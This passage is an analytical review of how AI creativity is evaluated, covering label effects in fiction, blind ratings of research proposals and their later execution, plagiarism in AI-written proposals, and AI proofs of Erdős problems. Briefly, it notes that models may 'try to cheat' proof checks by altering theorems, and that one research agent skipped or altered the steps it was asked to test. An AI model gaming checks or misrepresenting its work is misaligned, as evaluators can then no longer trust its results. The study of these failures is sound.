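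With only three stories on each side, the 6 per cent figure may reflect those particular stories more than human and AI writing in general. Adding readers doesn't solve this problem. Appel and colleagues used 200 stories and found no difference in enjoyment. The evidence for the label effect is stronger, because the same story could carry either label.

In two further experiments, 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to identify the human one. They succeeded 39 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 52 per cent in the second. The Villanova researchers concluded that people were "unable to tell the difference". That fits the second result, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but not the first. Readers in the first experiment evidently noticed a difference but took it as a sign of the wrong author. Readers with experience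 of AI systems did better, while familiarity with fiction didn't help.

### The size of the label effect

A University of Florida experiment found that people gave lower ratings to stories labelled as AI-written, regardless of who had written them (*People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, 2024). The largest body of evidence since then comes from researchers at Wharton, the University of Michigan and NYU Stern, who ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Participants rated poems and stories for quality, creativity and enjoyment, and some were told that a machine was the author. The researchers varied the narrator, form and emotional tone, and replaced human characters with aliens, animals and robots, but readers still gave lower ratings when a text was labelled as AI-written (PsyPost, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*).

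*The authenticity penalty* reports that the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, and that the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. The standardised difference was 0.24, or about a quarter of the usual spread of ratings. If you picked one reader from each group at random, the one who had seen the human label would have given the higher rating about 57 per cent of the time.

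An effect of that size would probably not have reversed the general readers' preference for fine-tuned models. They chose the AI passage for quality in 70 per cent of pairs, and a penalty of 0.24 would reduce that to roughly 64 per cent. The trained readers, who chose it in 58 per cent, would have been almost evenly divided. This estimate is rough, because labels may influence people more when they compare two texts side by side, and trained writers may care more about labels. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that their blind experiment can't settle the question.

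People's behaviour may differ from their ratings. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had ChatGPT write a story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown and gave 654 people the opening, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Participants rated the story and said how much money and work they would give up to finish reading it. In their own account, republished by WordDisk, Abel and Johnson report that people said they preferred the story with a human author, but most invested the same time and money whichever label they saw.

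Model judges have the same bias, according to *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025). An evaluator who uses a language model to compare human and machine writing should therefore hide the author from the model too.

### A bias to remove, or part of what readers value

One reading of these results is that the label biases judges, so evaluators should blind them to it. The words are the same under either label, so they can't explain a difference in ratings. False labels affect readers too, as false ages did when Hennessey's students rated collages. The penalty also hardly depends on what the text is like, and taking about the same amount off every machine story doesn't help decide which ones are more creative. *Il Foglio* goes further and calls the idea that a story is worth more because of the life behind it an aesthetic prejudice.

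The other interpretation is that authorship is part of what readers value. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* cites research showing that readers use their beliefs about an author's intentions to work out what a text means. In one experiment, people read identical metaphors attributed either to a famous twentieth-century poet or to a computer program. They found the metaphors more meaningful, understood them faster and came up with richer interpretations when the poet's name was attached. So the label can change how people read a text as well as how they rate it. If value includes what a text leads people to think, the same text is worth more to readers who believe the poet wrote it.

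This reading is most persuasive for personal writing. The sample passages for Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie in the imitation experiment include reflections on grief and on her father. A machine could write a similar passage that trained readers preferred in a blind test, but a reader who took it as testimony would be mistaken, because no one had lived through the loss it described. The objection is weaker for a story about aliens, because no one expects its author to have experienced the events, yet the label penalty was much the same for such stories.

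Some people object to AI authorship because of how the models were trained, regardless of how the writing reads. *Il Foglio* quotes Luke Kennard, who teaches creative writing at the University of Birmingham, calling AI code "based on a vast, stolen database of real-world texts". Someone who marks down a story for that reason may have a good moral case, but the mark no longer measures how creative the story is.

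Abel and Johnson's results count somewhat against the view that readers value human authorship for its own sake. Readers who did would presumably give up more to finish a human story than an AI one. It was a small test, though. People who have started a story may want to know how it ends whoever wrote it, and they might still prefer a human author when choosing a novel or a birthday poem.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers from the imitation experiment after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Many said that they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some doubted their own expertise. Several began to see the purpose of writing more in the process and intention behind it and less in the quality of the result. This may be a retreat to a criterion that machines can't meet, as Runco's appeal to process may be. The writers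 may also have always cared about process and intention but never needed to say so, because until recently a person had written every passage they read.

Blind ratings are better evidence of whether a text is creative than ratings from readers who know who wrote it, except under definitions that require the author to have intentions. A publisher that has to disclose that AI wrote a book needs ratings from readers who have been told. Evaluators can collect both by asking for a blind rating, revealing the author and asking again. The change between the two ratings would show how much authorship matters to each reader, and whether it matters more for a memoir than for a story about aliens.

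## Research ideas: novel on paper, useful when carried out

Raters can read a whole story before judging it, but the usefulness of a research proposal depends on experiments that nobody has run yet. Evaluators therefore tend to assess feasibility instead. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), for example, defines a feasible plan as one that a typical PhD-level researcher could realistically carry out in one or two months.

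Feasibility is a weak form of utility. A plan that nobody can carry out is useless, but a feasible plan can still be unoriginal, like repeating a well-known experiment or using a brick to build a wall. A researcher with three months for a project also wants to know whether the method will work and whether anyone will care if it does.

### Proposals from experts and from a model

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran a large blind comparison of research proposals. They had 49 researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, each write one proposal for a new technique for instructing language models, on a topic such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered the same topics. For each topic it retrieved published papers, generated 4,000 short ideas,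 removed near-duplicates to leave about 200, and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small trial, experts could only guess which of the rewritten proposals were the machine's.

Seventy-nine researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, rated the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing their origin. For a third set, one of the study's authors picked the best of the model's ideas instead of having the program do it.

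| Average rating | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas | Model's ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's advantage in novelty was statistically significant in every analysis the researchers ran. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could have been due to chance. Ratings varied a lot within each group, so if you drew one novelty rating at random from each of the first two columns, the model's would be higher only about five times in eight.

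The experts spent an average of 5.5 hours each, and 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. A typical participant ranked theirs in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The experiment therefore compared the ideas a program ranked highest out of a couple of hundred with one ordinary idea from each expert.

Reviewers also agreed very little. The researchers split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half sorted them the same way. The two halves matched 56.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The same calculation gives 66.0 per cent for reviewers of finished papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, and 71.9 per cent for papers on language models submitted to ICLR in 2024. Averages over a hundred or more reviews can still differ reliably, but the rating of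 any single proposal is weak evidence of its quality.

The overall ratings correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers who don't have to do the work apparently don't mark a plan down much for being hard to carry out. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) plots the same ratings as evidence that more novel ideas are less feasible, but the correlation between novelty and feasibility was only −0.07, too weak to show much of a trade-off.

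### Four thousand hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then paid 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the experts' ideas and 24 of the model's. The researchers did not know whose idea they had. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They worked about 4,400 hours in total. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

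| Average rating | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas led on all four ratings before they were carried out and trailed on all four afterward. With so few projects, the final differences between the two groups are not statistically significant if each idea counts once. The firmer result is that the ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly further. Neither group did well, since an overall rating of 4 on the review form means rejection by a major conference.

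The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Many had rated the proposals assuming that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that if they failed there might be no paper. Once there were results, reviewers based their ratings on them and noticed missing comparisons, high costs and badly chosen measures that they had overlooked in the plan.

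Some of the appeal of the model's proposals had come from planned work that was expensive to carry out. One proposal included a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a model judge to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained about the substitution. The planned study had raised the proposal's standing in the first round, much as a famous brand raised the ratings of products on Kickstarter. Researchers made the same substitution in six of the model's ideas and none of the experts', though leaving those six out does not change the result.

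The fall in novelty is more surprising, because nobody had changed the central methods. It probably happened because a finished paper has to state what the method does. Reviewers of the original proposals had often called the model's ideas vague, and a vague idea lets readers imagine something newer than what it describes. Reviewers in the second round could also count papers published up to December 2024 as earlier work, but this is a less likely explanation because it applied equally to the experts' ideas, which lost only 0.01.

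Researchers spent an average of 113 hours on the experts' ideas and 94 on the model's, so poorer execution might explain the difference. But reviewers found the two sets of papers equally faithful to the original plans and the code equally good. The researchers also dropped one project because the idea was too vague to carry out, so the averages leave out one of the least useful proposals.

The ratings ideas received as proposals barely correlated with the ratings they received after being carried out, which is discouraging for anyone who has to choose between proposals. For the overall rating, the correlation was −0.09 among the model's ideas and 0.16 among the experts'. For effectiveness, it was 0.17 among the model's and 0.02 among the experts'. With about 20 projects in each group, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, and noise in both sets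 of ratings would hide a real link. The experiment gives no sign that ratings of proposals pick out the projects that will succeed, but it can't show that those ratings are worthless.

### Looking for the source

A borrowed idea can still be useful, so the execution study could not settle whether the model's ideas were new. To test this, Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts a total of 50 AI-written research documents and changed the instructions, telling them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' program, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that produces whole papers.

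The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers whose work had supposedly been used. They confirmed a score of 5 for 14 per cent of the documents and a 4 for another 10 per cent, so at least 24 per cent had borrowed heavily. The figure is 36 per cent if it includes cases in which the researchers could not be reached. The experts thought only two of the 50 documents were completely original.

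One of the confirmed copies was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal that Si and colleagues printed as a sample of the model's work. Reviewers gave it an average overall score of 6, well above the average for either group. Every step matched a 2023 paper on measuring how confident a language model is in its answers, but the proposal used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ran to April 2024 and may well have included the 2023 paper, so the idea may not have been new to the model either.

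The search was biased towards finding plagiarism, because people who expect it may see it where there is only a resemblance. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi report no similar search of proposals written by people, so the 24 per cent can't be compared with a human rate. Reviewers in the 2024 study had called several of the human experts' ideas small variations on known techniques.

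Automatic novelty checks did badly. Si and colleagues' program compared each proposal with the ten most similar papers it could find, which removed only about 1 per cent of the proposals. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise each of 480 published papers as a new proposal.

| Checker | Copies caught |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, shown the source | 89% for both |
| The same models, searching an academic database | 51% and 69% |
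| The same models, relying on memory | 1% and 33% |
| OpenScholar, a literature-search system (36 copies) | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker (36 copies) | 0% |

Checkers could recognise a copy fairly easily once they had the original, but finding the original was hard. Every proposal in this test was a copy, so the figures don't show how often a checker would wrongly flag a proposal that was not copied.

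Human reviewers have the same difficulty. They compare an idea with the papers they remember and whatever they find in half an hour, and they can miss a source when the proposal describes its idea in new terms. Failing to think of a matching paper is therefore weak evidence that an idea is new, while finding one proves that it is old. Suppose three reviewers read a borrowed proposal and each has a 30 per cent chance of recognising the source. All three will miss it about a third of the time. If one spots it and gives 2 for novelty while the others give 7, the average is 5.3, which is higher than the experts' honest ideas scored in 2024. The average is misleading because it gives each reviewer who didn't know the paper as much weight as the one who did.

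### What the 2026 studies support

All of these experiments mainly used a 2024 model. In the introduction to their paper on creative priming, Albalak and colleagues cite three 2026 studies as evidence that models' scientific ideas are still less original than people's and stay close to familiar directions. At least two of those studies support a narrower claim.

In the largest survey, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues extracted the central puzzle from papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, had 26 models propose hypotheses, and asked the scientists who wrote the papers to rate the hypotheses. More than 5,000 gave usable answers. These raters know the surrounding literature unusually well, but they rated only the models' hypotheses and knew that models had written them. The survey therefore can't show whether experts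 find a model's hypotheses less novel than a colleague's.

Models without a reasoning stage proposed hypotheses that were similar to one another, as Si and colleagues' program had, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed hypotheses as varied as the human authors' own. Scientists occasionally hypothesised that an expected effect does not exist, in about 0.8 per cent of the papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the human authors had proposed such a hypothesis, no model did.

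Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion about variety in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They gave nine models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and sorted the resulting ideas by type. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12 per cent of the published ones. The instructions may have encouraged this by directing the models to look for gaps across the papers supplied. The study shows that models favour one kind of idea, but nobody rated the ideas for novelty, so it does not show that each idea is less original.

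The third study, by Antoniades and colleagues, concerns AI agents that search for better methods. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) cites it for the finding that original ideas remain rare even when the search aims for novelty. The 2026 paper also reports that, of 252 solutions by AI agents to machine-learning problems, only three still counted as novel after a manual review, and those three used familiar components in an unexpected way. But the agents' task was to get a high score, and using a standard technique that works is a sensible way to do that.

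In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models with a whole research community. They gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and checked them against papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but seldom used the same methods.

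An idea that nobody else had would fail a creativity test based on matching other people's work, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers blind. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those that matched no human paper did worst, so on the whole they were not good ideas that people had missed. The results are hard to compare directly with those from 2024, when reviewers expected the model's ideas to work about as well as the experts', because the earlier comparison was with ideas that took an afternoon and this one was with published research. Several of the models in the newer study, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were also their makers' smaller ones.

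### Model judges and automatic trials

Model judges have done badly at rating the novelty of research ideas. Bao and colleagues had models rate the authors' own hypotheses alongside machine-generated ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the machine-generated hypotheses 6.67 for novelty and the authors' 4.36, and DeepSeek-R1 also rated the machine-generated ones higher. The models scored nearly every idea in the upper middle of the scale, while experts scored weak ideas harshly.

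Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, compared a model judge's ratings of research ideas with what was later published. Llama 3.3 generated the ideas from literature published before June 2023, and Jiang scored them by looking for similar papers from the following 30 months, giving more credit for papers with many citations or a place at a leading conference. Among the ideas that drew on retrieved papers, those the judge rated more novel scored lower (a correlation of −0.29), and those it rated more feasible scored higher (0.25). Jiang concludes that the judge overvalues ideas that merely sound new. That may be right, but a truly unusual idea would also match no later papers, so the result can't distinguish between these explanations. Llama's training data also ran six months past the cut-off, so it may have included some of the papers the model was meant to anticipate.

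Training on experts' ratings helps models judge ideas. After Bao and colleagues trained a small model on their scientists' answers, it picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated more novel in 69 per cent of pairs in biology and 64 per cent in social science. Independent conference reviewers agree about pairs of papers 61 per cent of the time, though that is a different task, so the comparison is rough. In 2024, the best model judge that Si and colleagues tried agreed with their reviewers 53 per cent of the time. The trained model has learned what experts like when they read an idea, which the execution study suggests is a poor guide to what works.

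Trying out an idea is also becoming easier. In 2024, Si and colleagues built an agent to carry out proposals and found its results misleading, because it skipped or altered steps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had no trouble running real experiments that used hundreds of hours of computing. The agents worked on questions from two papers, and researchers who wrote those papers said the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. The agents did not answer the main questions, but they produced minor findings that interested these researchers. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) makes such trials part of its evaluation. People rate the ideas, an automated pipeline turns each one into a small study, and a model judge compares the results. Evaluators who do this must still check that the program tested the idea it was given.

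### What a rater can know from a proposal

A rater can often tell that a proposal is bad. Researchers who carried out the model's ideas found that one relied on a dataset that does not exist and others on datasets that lacked the necessary information, which a reviewer could have discovered in minutes. Raters can also estimate the cost, notice a missing comparison and recognise a method they have seen before.

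Reviewers can't tell whether a research idea is new just by reading it, and they can only guess whether it will work. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends reporting novelty and feasibility separately. Expected effectiveness should also have its own score, because it is a prediction that somebody can later check. To assess novelty, one person could search for earlier sources of the idea before anyone gives a score, and the report could state how long they searched. If they find a matching paper, its authors can confirm the match, and the other reviewers' higher novelty scores should no longer count.

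Ratings also depend on whether the rater would have to do the work. Si and colleagues' reviewers, who only had to score the ideas, rewarded novelty and excitement. Bao and colleagues asked scientists whether they would pursue each hypothesis themselves, and the probability that it was true carried more than twice as much weight as its novelty or feasibility. Failed experiments cost more in biology than in research on prompts, which may explain part of the difference. A funder who wants a bold idea and a student who needs a result by the summer could reasonably disagree about the value of the same proposal.

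## Mathematical proofs: correctness, novelty and importance judged separately

A computer can check every step of a finished mathematical proof, whereas reviewers of a research proposal have to guess whether the idea will work. Mathematicians search the literature for earlier solutions to settle whether the result is new, and ask people who know the field whether it matters. They can therefore judge an AI system's proof flawless even if the result was already known.

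### What a proof checker can settle

Lean is the usual proof checker in this work. A user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

A model might still try to cheat, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test of AI systems on open problems, uses an extra tool called Comparator. It rejects a submission that proves a similar but different theorem, redefines a term in the theorem, or adds the conclusion as an assumption.

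Lean checks a proof of whatever statement the user typed, which may not be the question the mathematician had in mind. For example, Problem 728 in the collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős asks how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. If a equals n, the two expressions are identical, so the condition holds for every b, and a + b − n, which then equals b, can be as large as you like. A proof of that would pass Lean but be too trivial to interest mathematicians.

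Erdős Problem #728, as posted online, did not make clear which restrictions Erdős intended. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, recounts that in January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle. Mathematicians on the website's forum decided that the proof answered only one reading of the question and called it a partial result. Two days later the systems had proved the version the forum had settled on. The final theorem keeps a and b between fixed fractions of n, which excludes the trivial case.

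Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, covering seven problems. They count only four of the seven as unambiguously solved. In one of the others, "density" had three possible meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under the third.

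*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the library that supplied many of these statements, includes easy special cases of its open problems. If a program disproves a case that should be true, a definition is probably wrong. This catches some mistakes, but a person still has to check whether the formal statement means what Erdős meant. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) add that passing a kernel's check doesn't show that a result is new or significant either.

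### Searching for an earlier solution

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists the Erdős problems and marks each as open or solved. Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, attempted 700 problems labelled "open". Jiang and colleagues report that it addressed 13 of them. Five solutions seemed new, and the other eight were already in the literature, but the people who maintained the labels had missed them. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, credits the agent with four autonomous solutions, not five.

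At least eight of the 700 problems labelled open had already been solved, and nobody knows how many of the other labels are wrong, so 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for solving open problems. The solutions to those eight are still useful to anyone who wants the answer, but they aren't H-creative, because somebody had the idea before.

Liu includes Problem 397 among the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved in early 2026. It turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof was still correct, but the result was not new.

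Terence Tao's public wiki, where mathematicians now record AI contributions to the Erdős problems case by case, separates solutions for which a search has found no earlier solution from those that repeat existing literature. The classification therefore depends on the search as well as the solution, and an entry has to be moved if somebody finds an earlier solution in an old paper.

The forum member KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for one to problem 728 and found none. Sothanaphan notes that one could still exist, because nobody can prove that it doesn't.

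A failed search for an earlier counterpart is stronger evidence of novelty when the searcher is more reliable. If 8 in 13 AI solutions to "open" problems have an earlier counterpart, as in the 700-problem study, and a good searcher finds it nine times in ten, the chance that one exists after a failed search is roughly 14 per cent. If the searcher finds it only half the time, as one model did when Gupta and Pruthi tested it on disguised research papers, the chance is roughly 44 per cent.

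Even when no one has solved a problem before, the method may be familiar. The proof of Problem 728 turns the question into one about how many carries occur when you add a number to itself in different bases, then finds numbers that produce many. Carl Pomerance had used the same idea in 2015 on a related question. The main difference Sothanaphan lists is that Pomerance dealt with a single fixed factor, while the new proof deals with a growing range of factors. Pomerance told forum members who asked that his argument could be modified to give a similar result, and he soon wrote up an extension with slightly stronger constants. The theorem was new, as far as anyone knows, but the method needed only modest changes, and Liu calls the problem open but minor.

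Adamczewski and Bloom deal with novelty before the test begins. Their benchmark contains 68 conjectures that nobody had solved by August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems because they seemed the most difficult and interesting. Specialists have worked on most of them for decades, so an overlooked solution is much less likely than for a forgotten problem. Other collections depend on repeated checking. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another set of open problems, dropped a group theory question from an earlier version after its answer turned up in the literature.

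Choosing open problems prevents a model from reproducing a memorised solution, but Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may still repackage existing ideas. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and experts need time to tell whether a proof contains new ideas.

Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000, the same model solved five. It disproved one of these conjectures six times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. Its two disproofs of another conjecture were essentially the same. Counting distinct proofs is the mathematical version of counting distinct answers to one prompt.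 Adamczewski and Bloom call the question of when two proofs differ subtle and subjective, and it can't be settled with Lean.

### Nine opinions of one disproof

Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length one form four pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Pushing the square over into two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five such pairs. In 1946 Erdős asked how quickly the maximum number of these pairs grows with the number of points, n. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured, as most experts came to believe, that no arrangement could do substantially better.

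In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model showed that he was wrong by finding arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. In one explicit version ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need to be about 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10³⁷ for the extra factor, n^ε, to double the number of pairs. Nobody will ever arrange that many points, so the result is valuable for what mathematicians can learn from it.

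Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version with comments. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) identifies which parts were already known. Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple number system, and he obtained more pairs of points at unit distance by using more prime numbers within it. The model kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of ever larger number systems. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich's work had established that suitable sequences exist, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built ones with stronger properties than the proof needed. An important counting step resembles one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Letting the number system grow without limit was new to this problem.

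All nine regard the disproof as a real achievement, but they differ about its originality. Arul Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, extension of the one Erdős used. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like the nine would have found a counterexample if they had come together to look for one and spent as long on it as they did on the model's solution.

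Wood's comparison gives the experts a large part of the answer by telling them to look for a counterexample. She says that without the model's proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble them. According to Bloom, a human discoverer would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to doubt Erdős, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough number theory to finish the proof. Few people would have met all four conditions.

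Two of the others explain why the idea was hard to find even for someone with the right knowledge. Will Sawin shows that replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one gives the same bound, so trying them one at a time wouldn't suggest that a whole sequence would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample himself and had thought of using larger and larger systems, but he found this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. He adds that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

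Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits of hints would mean about a thousand possibilities, and thirty bits about a billion. Gowers would also give more weight to a surprising hint. "Look for a counterexample" is only one bit, but he would count it as more because the idea had never occurred to him. This is close to Simonton's idea of surprise as low prior expectation, with experts supplying the expectation.

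By this measure, Gowers guesses that the disproof is fairly simple, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a bound in a closely related problem would need a much longer series of hints. Nobody has calculated the measure for either proof. He still says that if a person had submitted the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, he would have recommended it without hesitation. So a result can be important enough for a leading journal even when its ideas are close to what experts already knew.

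Bloom divides importance further, into how impressive the solution was and what it taught mathematicians. The problem was one of Erdős's favourites, and solving it was impressive. He gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the solution taught mathematicians something about geometry. It showed that deep number theory is more relevant to such questions than anyone suspected, but it brought none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

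Wood also points out that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related work. If a person had left out those references, colleagues would assume they had found the ideas independently. A model has in some sense seen all of that work, so colleagues can't assume the same of it. The problem of borrowed research ideas arises here too, although in this case the combination of ideas was new.

These opinions were not blind, since everyone knew that a model had written the proof. Daniel Litt says that two OpenAI researchers asked him to check it. In his question about the *Annals*, Gowers tries to set the author aside, but only hypothetically.

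### Solving as a proxy for understanding

By late 2026, AI systems were producing proofs for much more famous problems. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can also break down without an outside force, though Liu notes that the pair had not released its numerical part.

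A result on a famous problem is not necessarily important. Liu considers the forced version of the fluid problem much easier and less interesting than the unforced one. In July, Alpöge and Claude disproved the famous Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, but experts cared mostly about the two-dimensional case, which was still open.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Its central claim is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight (quoted in Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*). The medallists argue that companies are damaging the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days.

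The argument resembles the objection to using word tests on machines, that a high score can mean less for a program than for a person. A person who solved a hard problem usually came to understand it and could explain it to others. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Checking the proof in Lean establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't give anyone the insight that mathematicians had hoped a proof would bring.

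The style of models' proofs may add to the difficulty. Li and colleagues had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. About 40 per cent of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent in the standard human proofs, which relied more on results already proved. They did not test whether readers found the models' proofs harder to follow, so the evidence is only suggestive.

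In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but observes that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for output. He finds it strange to blame machines for being good at producing it. His complaint about the profession is fair, but it doesn't make solved problems a better measure of understanding. Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but remain poor at the rest of mathematics. Gowers, who did not sign the declaration, had already guessed in his remarks on the unit distance proof that AI would soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

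Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians' understanding has always been partial. They routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood, so a checked machine proof adds to their tools. He also says that machine proofs may force people to decide what is worth understanding.

The unit distance case gives Nguyen's view some support. Within weeks, people had shortened the disproof, identified its sources and worked out why nobody had found it before. Bloom likewise found a more natural way to describe GPT-6 Astra's disproof of what was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, dating from 1931. A machine's solution can lead to understanding if people do this kind of follow-up work.

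There may be too few specialists to judge all the results that AI helps produce. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. Among the papers that disclosed substantial use of AI, they found 717 records of named open problems, 510 of which the papers described as fully resolved. Jin and colleagues did not check these claims. Nine specialists examined the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and they can't do the same for hundreds of results.

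*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with Gowers's childhood attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but he noticed that if you write down the cubes and keep taking differences between neighbours, you end up with 6 every time, and that a similar rule holds for other powers. The rule was long known, so he would get no credit for novelty after a literature search, and he solved no open problem. But judged by understanding, which is the medallists' own standard, the time was well spent.

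### Fields without a proof checker

No program can certify that a poem works or that an advertisement will sell shoes. Some fields have partial substitutes for a proof checker, such as tests for a computer program or experiments for a chemical prediction, but these establish less than a proof does. They can also check the wrong thing, as Lean does when someone enters the wrong theorem. The agent that Si and colleagues built made this mistake when it altered the proposals it was meant to test.

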